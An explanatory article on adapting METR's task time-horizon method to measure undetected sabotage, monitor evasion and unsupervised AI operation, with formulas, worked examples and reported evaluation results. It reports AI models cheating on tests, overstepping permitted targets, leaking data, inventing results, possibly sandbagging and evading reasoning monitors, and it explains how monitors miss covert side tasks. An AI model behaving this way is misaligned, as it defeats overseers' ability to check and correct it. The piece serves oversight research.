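# Applying the Task Time-Horizon Method to Sabotage, Monitor Evasion and Unsupervised Operation

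## How a task time horizon is measured

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it, on which the model has an even chance of success. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length on which it should succeed four times in five. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They did the work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. They argued that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and that benchmarks share no common scale, so nobody could compare GPT-2 directly with a 2025 model. They used human time as the common scale.

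The systems tested are AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it in a loop until it submits an answer. Nearly all published horizons describe openly assigned work with a checkable result. Safety researchers have reason to want horizons for other outcomes, such as sabotage that nobody notices or a long job that nobody checks. Whether those horizons would be meaningful depends on the steps of the original procedure and the assumptions behind each step.

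### From tasks to success rates

Kwa and colleagues began with a suite of 170 tasks from three sources, each scored by a script. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of varied software tasks that take humans from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, so that the scale could measure models from before 2023. In one 3-second task, the agent picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

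The researchers then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom METR calls baseliners and who had about five years' experience on average. On HCAST, baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the agents, under screen and audio recording, with bonuses for finishing and for beating other baseliners' times. In total, baseliners made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow finisher. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human baseline. RE-Bench needed a different rule because its baseliners were told to get the best score they could, and its tasks had no point at which they counted as finished. Kwa and colleagues assigned each of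 those tasks eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

The agents attempted each task about eight times. METR now runs each agent six times per task, according to its public results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring without doing the intended work, and the reviewers re-score the affected runs. Every attempt is recorded as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, the pass threshold is set at roughly human level, so partial progress on a hard problem usually counts as zero.

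### The curve and the formula

What comes out is a success rate for each model on each task, alongside a human time for each task. The next step fits a curve through those points, one model at a time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the task's human time, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies two parameters for each agent. One is $h$, the 50% time horizon: when $t = h$ the bracket is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. The other is the slope $\beta$, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to grasp as odds:

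$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The choice of curve implies that every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-\beta}$, whatever the starting length, which is a strong empirical claim.

The approach borrows from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Kwa and colleagues made one change, which was to set each task's difficulty beforehand as the time it takes humans, rather than infer it from how agents performed. The result is therefore measured in hours, and it can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on.

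To choose $h$ and $\beta$, the fit maximises a weighted log-likelihood, which METR set out in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions:

$$\sum_{i} w_i \big[S_i \log p_i + (1 - S_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$$

For task $i$, $S_i$ is the agent's observed success rate, $p_i$ is the success rate the curve predicts, and $w_i$ is the task's weight. The weights account for task families, which are groups of similar tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so twenty tasks from one family provide less information than twenty unrelated tasks. Each task therefore gets the weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four stand-alone tasks. METR's current suite has about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks each.

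With both parameters in hand, the horizon at any success rate $p$ follows from solving the formula for $t$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is $h$. At $p = 0.8$ it equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon $h$ of 4 hours and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6. On a 1-hour task, $\log 4 - \log 1$ is 1.39. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.83, and $\sigma(0.83)$ is about 0.70, so the agent should succeed on about 70 percent of attempts. On a 16-hour task, the difference is −1.39 and the predicted success rate is about 30 percent. The agent's 80% horizon is $4 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or 0.40 hours (about 24 minutes), which is a tenth of its 50% horizon. This ratio depends only on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 1, the same 4-hour horizon would give an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

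A slope $\beta$ of 0.6 is realistic. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, and it hides how much of the variation in success is between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves much of its difficulty for a model unexplained.

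The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the horizon would vary if METR had happened to collect different data. The procedure draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. Finally, it recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 such samples. Resampling attempts accounts for chance variation between runs, while resampling tasks and families accounts for which tasks happened to be in the suite. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The intervals do not cover errors in the human times.

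If the suite happens to contain easy two-hour tasks, every model's measured horizon will be too long. Because all the models share this error, Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than the value for any one model.

### Where the measurements stand

To get the trend, METR regresses the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date and converts the slope into a doubling time. In the paper's current version, the 50% horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). It doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter and double at nearly the same pace.

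In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed (196.5 days, against 195.8 in METR's last calculation with the old suite), although METR carried over the old values for models from before 2023. The new tasks made growth look faster for later models, reducing the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Two months later METR removed a penalty term it had mistakenly included in the fit. The term had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. METR calculated the January doubling times before this correction, so those for the recent periods are probably a little too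 short.

These are corrected values for three models, as Metavert read them from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

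From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubles but the 80% horizon barely changes. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is also wide, with an upper limit five times the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR has to bracket a model between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With few failures on the longest tasks, the data only weakly limit how high the horizon could be. The human times for these tasks are also uncertain, since METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

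By May 2026 the task suite had reached its limit. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model at roughly 16 hours. The tracker's log had no newer entry when Metavert checked it in October.

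METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models' abilities in AI research and development. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls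 between the two recent rates under Time Horizon 1.1. Both the task length and the doubling time come from a journalist's paraphrase of another journalist's report, so they are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

### Three outcomes other than finishing the job

Oversight researchers care about outcomes other than whether an agent passes a test. In a typical oversight test, the agent has a main task, which it is openly assigned, and a side task, which its instructions tell it to do without the monitor noticing. The side task stands in for sabotage. The monitor is a model or a person that reads the record of the run and scores how suspicious it looks. Runs that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs flagged at that threshold. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a threshold strict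 enough to catch every sabotage attempt could also flag half the innocent runs.

*Undetected sabotage* means that the agent completes a harmful side task and the monitor does not flag the run. The percent uncaught is the share of all runs that end this way.

*Monitor evasion* is the share of runs that the monitor failed to flag, counting only runs in which the agent carried out the side task.

*Unsupervised operation* means work that an agent completes to an acceptable standard without human intervention. It involves no side task and need not involve bad intent.

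A simple product connects sabotage and evasion:

$$P(\text{uncaught}) = P(\text{side task done}) \times P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{side task done})$$

If the hypothetical agent above completes 70 percent of one-hour side tasks, and the monitor misses half of those, then 35 percent of runs end in undetected sabotage. The completion rate and the monitor's miss rate can change differently as tasks get longer. The completion rate reflects ordinary capability, and a time horizon already describes something close to it. The original method does not cover how the miss rate changes with task length.

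Unsupervised operation is the outcome that people most often confuse with the time horizon. According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A 12-hour horizon is therefore no evidence that people can leave the agent unsupervised for 12 hours.

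### What a transfer has to assume

Four things have to hold before the same curve can describe any of these outcomes.

The method needs a clear success label because the fit uses only passes and fails. In METR's suite, a script scores each run and people check for cheating. For undetected sabotage, a run succeeds only if the agent completes the side task and the monitor doesn't flag it. Flagging depends on the monitor and its threshold, so the same run can succeed against one monitor and fail against another, and the resulting horizon would describe a pairing of agent and monitor. For unsupervised operation, the difficulty is defining "acceptable". METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

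**A human time for each task.** METR's baseliners generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. For sabotage, the equivalent would be a person who does both the main task and the side task while trying to stay unnoticed. Their time would include the covert overhead, which is the extra time that secrecy requires. Timing only the side task is simpler, but it measures a different job. Evasion alone has no obvious human time, because going unflagged is a property of how someone did the work.

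The method assumes that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. This holds well on average for METR's tasks, where a straight line in the logarithm of human time explains about 83 percent of the variation in success rates averaged across models. But the decline is less even than the formula implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between log time and difficulty. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

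For evasion there is no such record, and length could plausibly affect it in either direction. A longer side task may leave more traces for the monitor to find, but a longer main task buries them in more material. If the rate of evasion does not change with length, $\beta$ is close to zero, the exponent $1/\beta$ becomes very large, and the formula gives horizons of microseconds or millennia. The logistic curve also has to approach 100 percent as task length approaches zero. It would not fit a monitor that catches half of even the shortest side tasks, because the percent uncaught would then never rise above 50 at any length.

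A time horizon is an average over a chosen suite of tasks, so the suite needs to be representative. The choice of tasks matters a great deal even for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working autonomously, succeed on 46 percent of its own research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and on 35 percent of those that need four to eight. Task length therefore matters there, as it does in METR's results, but success differed far more between some types of task. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Newsroom America reports a starker case from the November update, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful.

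People do software work every day, so researchers can describe the population of tasks that a suite should represent and could in principle sample it. Sabotage by AI agents has no comparable stock of cases. Sabotage is also harder to sample than ordinary work because a saboteur with any choice would pick the side tasks and moments that suited it, so an average over a researcher's suite could understate how often it would succeed.

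## What counts as a success

Undetected sabotage needs a completed side task and no flag from the monitor. A stricter definition also requires the agent to finish the main task, because work that fails its checks gives people a reason to look at it closely. Call a finished main task $M$, a completed side task $S$ and an unflagged run $U$. The chance that all three happen in one run is

$$P(M, S, U) = P(M) \times P(S \mid M) \times P(U \mid M, S)$$

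The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the share of runs with a finished main task in which the agent also finished the side task. The third is the share of runs with both tasks finished that the monitor does not flag.

Suppose an agent finishes 80 percent of its main tasks and completes the side task in 70 percent of those runs, and the monitor misses half of the runs in which the agent did both. The rate of undetected sabotage is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Now suppose the overseer gets too many false alarms and raises the score needed to flag a run, so the monitor misses 80 percent of the runs in which the agent did both. The rate rises to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45, although the agent has not changed.

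Researchers cannot get this number by measuring the success rates separately and multiplying them, because an agent that can finish the main task is probably better at the side task too. If the agent above completes 30 percent of side tasks when it fails the main task, its side-task rate over all runs is 62 percent. Using 0.62 instead of 0.7 would give 25 percent rather than 28. A shared limit on time or tokens could instead make the product too high, because effort spent on one task is unavailable for the other.

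METR used a looser label in its January 2026 side-task experiment, where the "percent uncaught" metric ignores whether the agent finished the main task. The better label depends on the harm. A fault planted in a program matters only if someone accepts the program and uses it, so the label should require the agent to finish the main task. The looser label suits harms such as a leaked password, which does damage even if the program never runs.

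### What the joint rate depends on

A sabotage horizon depends on the agent, the monitor and the false-positive rate. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of the agent's innocent runs. This makes monitors easier to compare, because a suspicion score of 0.12 from one model may not mean the same as 0.12 from another. But a 5 percent rate may produce more false alarms than an overseer can check. A company whose agents make 10,000 innocent runs a day would get 500 false alarms. If its staff could check only 50, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, and its monitor would probably miss more sabotage than it did in the test.

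Whether a run counts as "not flagged" depends partly on how the evaluator scores transcripts that are too long for the monitor to read. METR gave them a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23 percent of runs for the oldest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 percent for DeepSeek R1, and less than 4 percent for the others. An overseer could equally hold back every run the monitor cannot read, and those runs would then count as caught instead of missed. The choice matters for a time horizon because long tasks tend to produce long transcripts. Under METR's rule, evasion could rise with task length simply because more transcripts are too long for the monitor to read.

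The joint rate can also fall with task length because the main task gets harder, even if concealment doesn't. The hypothetical agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 finishes about 70 percent of one-hour main tasks and 30 percent of 16-hour ones. If the side-task success rate stays at 0.7 and the monitor still misses half of the completed sabotage, undetected sabotage falls from about 24 percent of runs at one hour to about 11 percent at 16 hours.

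The joint rate can fall even when concealment gets easier. If the monitor's miss rate rose from 50 percent on the one-hour tasks to 80 percent on the 16-hour ones, the joint rate would still drop from 24 percent to 17 percent. Someone who saw only the joint rate could conclude that long tasks are safer to hand over, even though the monitor performs much worse on them.

Whether a 50% horizon exists can depend on the threshold. When the monitor misses half, this agent's joint rate stays below 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 at every length, so there is no 50% horizon. At the laxer threshold, the ceiling is 0.56, and the joint rate crosses 50% at a main-task length of about seven minutes.

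Reporting the three factors separately at each task length is therefore safer. METR did part of this by also publishing results for only the runs in which the agent completed the side task. This removes the effect of ordinary failure but introduces a selection effect, because the remaining runs are not a random sample. A weak agent completes mostly easy side tasks, so its evasion rate describes easy ones, while a stronger agent's rate includes harder ones. The same can happen with task length, since the long tasks that an agent finishes may be the unusually simple ones.

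### What pass or fail leaves out

In the worked example, a pass-or-fail label treats three quite different results as the same failure:

| Outcome | Stricter threshold | Laxer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks done, not flagged | 28% | 45% |
| Both tasks done, flagged | 28% | 11% |
| Main task done, side task not done | 24% | 24% |
| Main task not done | 20% | 20% |

Only the first row counts as a success for the agent. For an overseer, the second row is very different from the other failures because a flag provides evidence to act on. The overseer can stop the agent, go through its earlier work and look for the same behaviour in other copies of the model. If the agent attempts the side task, fails and goes unnoticed, the overseer learns nothing, and the agent may get another chance. The likelihood that it is caught before it succeeds is a separate calculation. Two agents could both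 have a 28 percent rate of undetected sabotage, even if one is caught in all its other runs and the other is never caught. The first would probably be taken out of use within a day.

If people read the flag only after the side task has taken effect, a "caught" run may be as harmful as an uncaught one, though they can at least begin to repair the damage.

Reducing the monitor's score to "caught" or "missed" loses detail in the same way. In METR's experiment, GPT-5 as monitor missed very few of the clearer and longer side tasks, and it scored those few just below its threshold. They get the same label as runs that the monitor scored as entirely innocent, even though lowering the threshold slightly would catch only the near misses.

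Researchers could fit each outcome's share of runs against task length separately. They would need more runs, since each category would contain only some of the data, but they could then distinguish an agent that gets worse at sabotage as tasks get longer from one that gets caught more often.

### One model, three horizons

Ordinary time horizons already depend on how evaluators label misconduct. In June 2026, that choice changed the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20 (METR, 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*). METR ran the model on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

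Besides reward hacking, METR's definition of cheating covers the use of methods that a task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
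| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR concluded that none of these figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at the recent rates under Time Horizon 1.1.

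The result is so sensitive because it depends on few tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Failures on the longest tasks do the most to lower the estimate, so relabelling them as passes raises it a lot. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

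The three treatments also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as asked, which may understate what it can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve honestly. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures, and the remaining data overstate its ability.

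METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This judgement is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

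All three treatments apply only to cheating that reviewers detect. If a model cheats and nobody notices, the run counts as an honest pass. An ordinary time horizon therefore depends partly on how well reviewers detect cheating, and a model that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon.

Researchers running a sabotage test have to make the same kind of decision several times in each run. They have to decide whether an agent that cheated on the main task has completed it, and whether a flag counts when something other than the side task triggered it. METR's experiment used only the monitor's score, so a flag raised for the wrong reason still counted as a catch.

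### Capability and propensity

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was hard to score because it involved both capability and propensity. An agent's capability is what it can do when it is told to and helped to do its best. Its propensity is how often it does something without being told. The time horizon is meant to measure capability, and so is METR's side-task experiment, since its agents act on instructions. METR says it focused on capability when testing GPT-5.6 Sol because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

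The rate of undetected sabotage in ordinary use depends on both:

$$P(\text{undetected sabotage}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{done and not flagged} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If an agent attempted sabotage in one run out of 10,000 and got away with 28 percent of its attempts, it would succeed 28 times in a million runs. A sabotage horizon estimates only the share of attempts that succeed.

The first factor is hard to measure because it depends heavily on the situation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes one of OpenAI's methods, deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. In about 0.25 percent of cases on coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading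 sensitive data to unapproved services or inventing research results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a very different number for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol do not contradict each other, because the tests count different behaviour, but an estimate of how often it misbehaves could differ by a factor of nearly 200 depending on the test used.

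Propensity might also change with task length. In its system card, a report on its tests of a model, OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, "particularly over long trajectories" (quoted in Transformer). If agents overstep more often in long runs, this would affect both the risk of sabotage and any label for unattended work, but a capability curve would not show it.

### Refusals, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

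A capability test can accidentally measure propensity. In the worked example, the agent completed the side task in 70 percent of the runs in which it finished the main task. That result could describe an agent that attempts every side task and fails at 30 percent of them, or one that refuses 30 percent and completes the rest. Both agents score 70 percent, but the second is more capable and would be more dangerous if someone removed its tendency to refuse.

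In METR's experiment, OpenAI's o3-pro refused far more than the other agents. It almost always refused to install software with a known severe vulnerability or to run a tool that searches a system for weaknesses, and it often refused a harmless side task as well. Counting these refusals as failures makes the agent look less capable of sabotage than it is. Restricting the results to completed side tasks keeps refusals out of the evasion rate, but o3-pro's rate then mostly describes side tasks that looked harmless.

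Evaluators can avoid much of this by testing versions of a model without its usual safeguards. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measured the hacking ability of OpenAI models that lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks.

Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and sometimes training to get a model's best performance. When measuring ordinary horizons, METR first tries a model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, then runs the separate test suite. In the side-task experiment, METR had not optimised the agents for handling two tasks at once, and only a small minority of runs involved any interesting attempt at concealment. METR thinks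 better elicitation might improve the agents' performance substantially.

Results from ordinary capability tests are usually treated as lower limits. For example, Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and the institute stressed that its results show only minimum capabilities. A rate of undetected sabotage can't be read the same way, because METR's monitors also lacked good elicitation. Poor prompting of the agent makes the rate too low, while poor prompting of the monitor makes it too high, so nobody can say whether the measured rate is a lower or an upper limit without knowing which effect is larger.

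Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest of these biases to correct because the agent produces it on purpose. An agent could fail side tasks that it was able to do in order to appear harmless, and the failures would be labelled as a lack of ability. A monitor model could also deliberately fail to flag sabotage that it was able to recognise.

One check is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. This check depends on how informative the reasoning is, and there are signs that the check is getting weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (a post by the blogger thezvi) quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at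 evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and that it shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested.

Fewer mentions of being tested would not establish that a model is unaware of tests. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautioned in its system card that the model might still recognise tests without mentioning it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

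For this reason METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was open. OpenAI had detected and reported the misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying behaviour. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's later drop from 48 percent to zero is consistent with a model that has learned to stay within its limits, but also with one that recognises the test. Evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to distinguish the two, and METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation does not provide that access.

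## Which human time to use, and how accurately it is known

A run with two tasks has more than one possible human time. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes for the main task, 10 minutes for the side task alone, and 75 minutes to do both while keeping the side task hidden. A colleague who later checks the work needs 20 minutes to find the side task. Researchers could plot the same success rates against any of these four times, and each choice would give a different horizon.

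| Human time on the axis | In the example | What a 50% horizon would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | 60 minutes | The length of job in which sabotage goes undetected half the time |
| Side task alone | 10 minutes | The amount of harmful work that goes undetected half the time |
| Both tasks, covertly | 75 minutes | The length of a whole job, secrecy included, that succeeds half the time |
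| A reviewer's search | 20 minutes | How long a problem must take to find before it goes undetected half the time |

An overseer knows the main task's human time before handing over a job, and METR's suite already includes that time for 228 tasks. But a 60-minute job can contain a side task that takes one minute or one hour, so the horizon would depend heavily on which side tasks the researchers attached to which jobs. Timing the side task alone gives the closest match to an ordinary horizon. But it leaves out the extra work of keeping the side task secret, and it gives the same time whether the main job takes 20 minutes or 20 hours.

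The covert time for both tasks includes the time spent hiding the side task, but 60 of the 75 minutes are honest work. Subtracting them leaves a covert overhead of 15 minutes, of which ten are spent on the side task itself and five on hiding it. Researchers can't separate the ten from the five with only two timings. They would need a third group of people who do both tasks openly.

A reviewer's search time measures how hard detection is. As it increases, the agent should succeed more often and a monitor less often, so the monitor could have its own time horizon. Unsupervised operation has no side task, so only the main task's time and the reviewer's time apply.

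There is a little evidence on how long review takes. Kwa and colleagues had people score agents' solutions to real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors averaged 8 minutes per solution and the repository's maintainers 3.5 minutes, and every issue took less time to score than to fix. Maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for contractors. These reviewers were judging whether honest work was good enough to merge. Finding a deliberately hidden fault could take far longer, and some reviewers would never find it. The time they spent searching would be only a lower bound on the time needed, so averaging only the successful searches would understate how hard the best-hidden faults are to find.

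### Peters's deception horizon

Sean Peters's *Scrapped Proposal* (2025) sets out a full measurement design based on the covert overhead. Peters wrote it in August and had abandoned it by October.

The first stage times people. Each expert starts with a few very short reference tasks, which give a rough measure of personal speed. The expert then works through a set of tasks, doing some as the main task alone and others as the main task plus a side task that the expert tries to keep hidden. Nobody does the same task twice, and the assignment is balanced so that each condition covers the range of difficulty. The clock starts when the expert opens the problem statement. If time runs out, the run still counts as evidence that the task takes at least that long. For task $j$, with human time $t_{T,j}$ for the main task and $t_{TC,j}$ for both, Peters defines two quantities:

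$$\Delta_j = t_{TC,j} - t_{T,j}, \qquad \delta_j = \log t_{TC,j} - \log t_{T,j}$$

The first is the covert overhead in seconds or minutes. The second is the logarithm of the ratio between the two times.

No monitor runs while the experts work. Peters chose this so that the human times would stay the same whichever agent or monitor he tested later, and every pairing could be plotted on the same axis. As a result, nothing tests how well the experts hid the side task. He planned a small bonus for concealment, but the checks he gives as examples establish only that the side task was done, so an expert who did it carelessly would record a short overhead. METR, by contrast, counts a baseline only when the person reaches the required score.

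In the second stage, agents attempt the same tasks several times each with a monitor watching live. An attempt counts as a success only under the stricter joint label, which requires the main task too. For each pairing of agent $U$ and monitor $M$, Peters fits a logistic curve to the success rate as a function of $\Delta$, constrained so that success never rises as overhead grows. The deception horizon is the overhead at which the curve crosses one half:

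$$p_{U,M}(\Delta_{50}) = 0.5, \qquad H_{50}(U,M) = \Delta_{50}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks with 15 minutes of overhead has a deception horizon of 15 minutes against that monitor. If the agent's success rate doesn't cross 50% within the range of tasks tested, the results give only a bound on the horizon. Two monitors could be compared by the ratio of the same agent's horizons against them, and a regression of $\log H_{50}$ on agent release date would give the horizon's doubling time for each monitor.

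Peters gives two rules for setting the monitor's threshold, and they would produce different horizons from the same runs. In one place he calibrates every monitor to a shared schedule of false-positive rates, and in another he runs each with its default settings because, he argues, a usable monitor needs a false-positive rate below about 0.01 percent. His confidence intervals resample human runs and agent attempts but hold the tasks fixed, so they would leave out error from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error in its own estimates.

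Peters planned to spend $23,500 on a first phase that used estimated human times, and to pay experts about $100 an hour only if that phase passed. To pass, the phase had to show that agents succeeded less often as difficulty rose, that at least one monitor detected clearly more than a baseline, and that at least one type of task gave a clean signal.

### Minutes or ratios

Although Peters calls $\delta$ the difficulty of a task, he fits the curve against $\Delta$, and the two can disagree badly. Take a main task that goes from 60 minutes to 75 when a person adds the side task, and another that goes from 480 minutes to 495. Both have an overhead of 15 minutes. Their log ratios are

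$$\log\frac{75}{60} = 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{495}{480} = 0.03$$

The tasks are equally hard when measured in minutes, but the first is about seven times harder when measured by ratio. The eight-hour task would need two hours of overhead to have the same ratio.

Each axis relies on a guess about how monitors detect covert work. Minutes are the right unit if detection depends on the amount of covert work, regardless of how much honest work surrounds it. The ratio is right if detection depends on the covert share of the run, so that 15 minutes of covert work are harder to notice in a day's work than in an hour's. Choosing between them requires data on evasion at different task lengths as well as human timings, and METR's side-task experiment had human times for only a few of its tasks.

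The ratio does have the practical advantage of staying the same when a worker is slower by the same factor in both conditions. If a worker takes five times as long, 60 and 75 minutes become 300 and 375. The overhead grows from 15 minutes to 75, but the log ratio is still 0.22.

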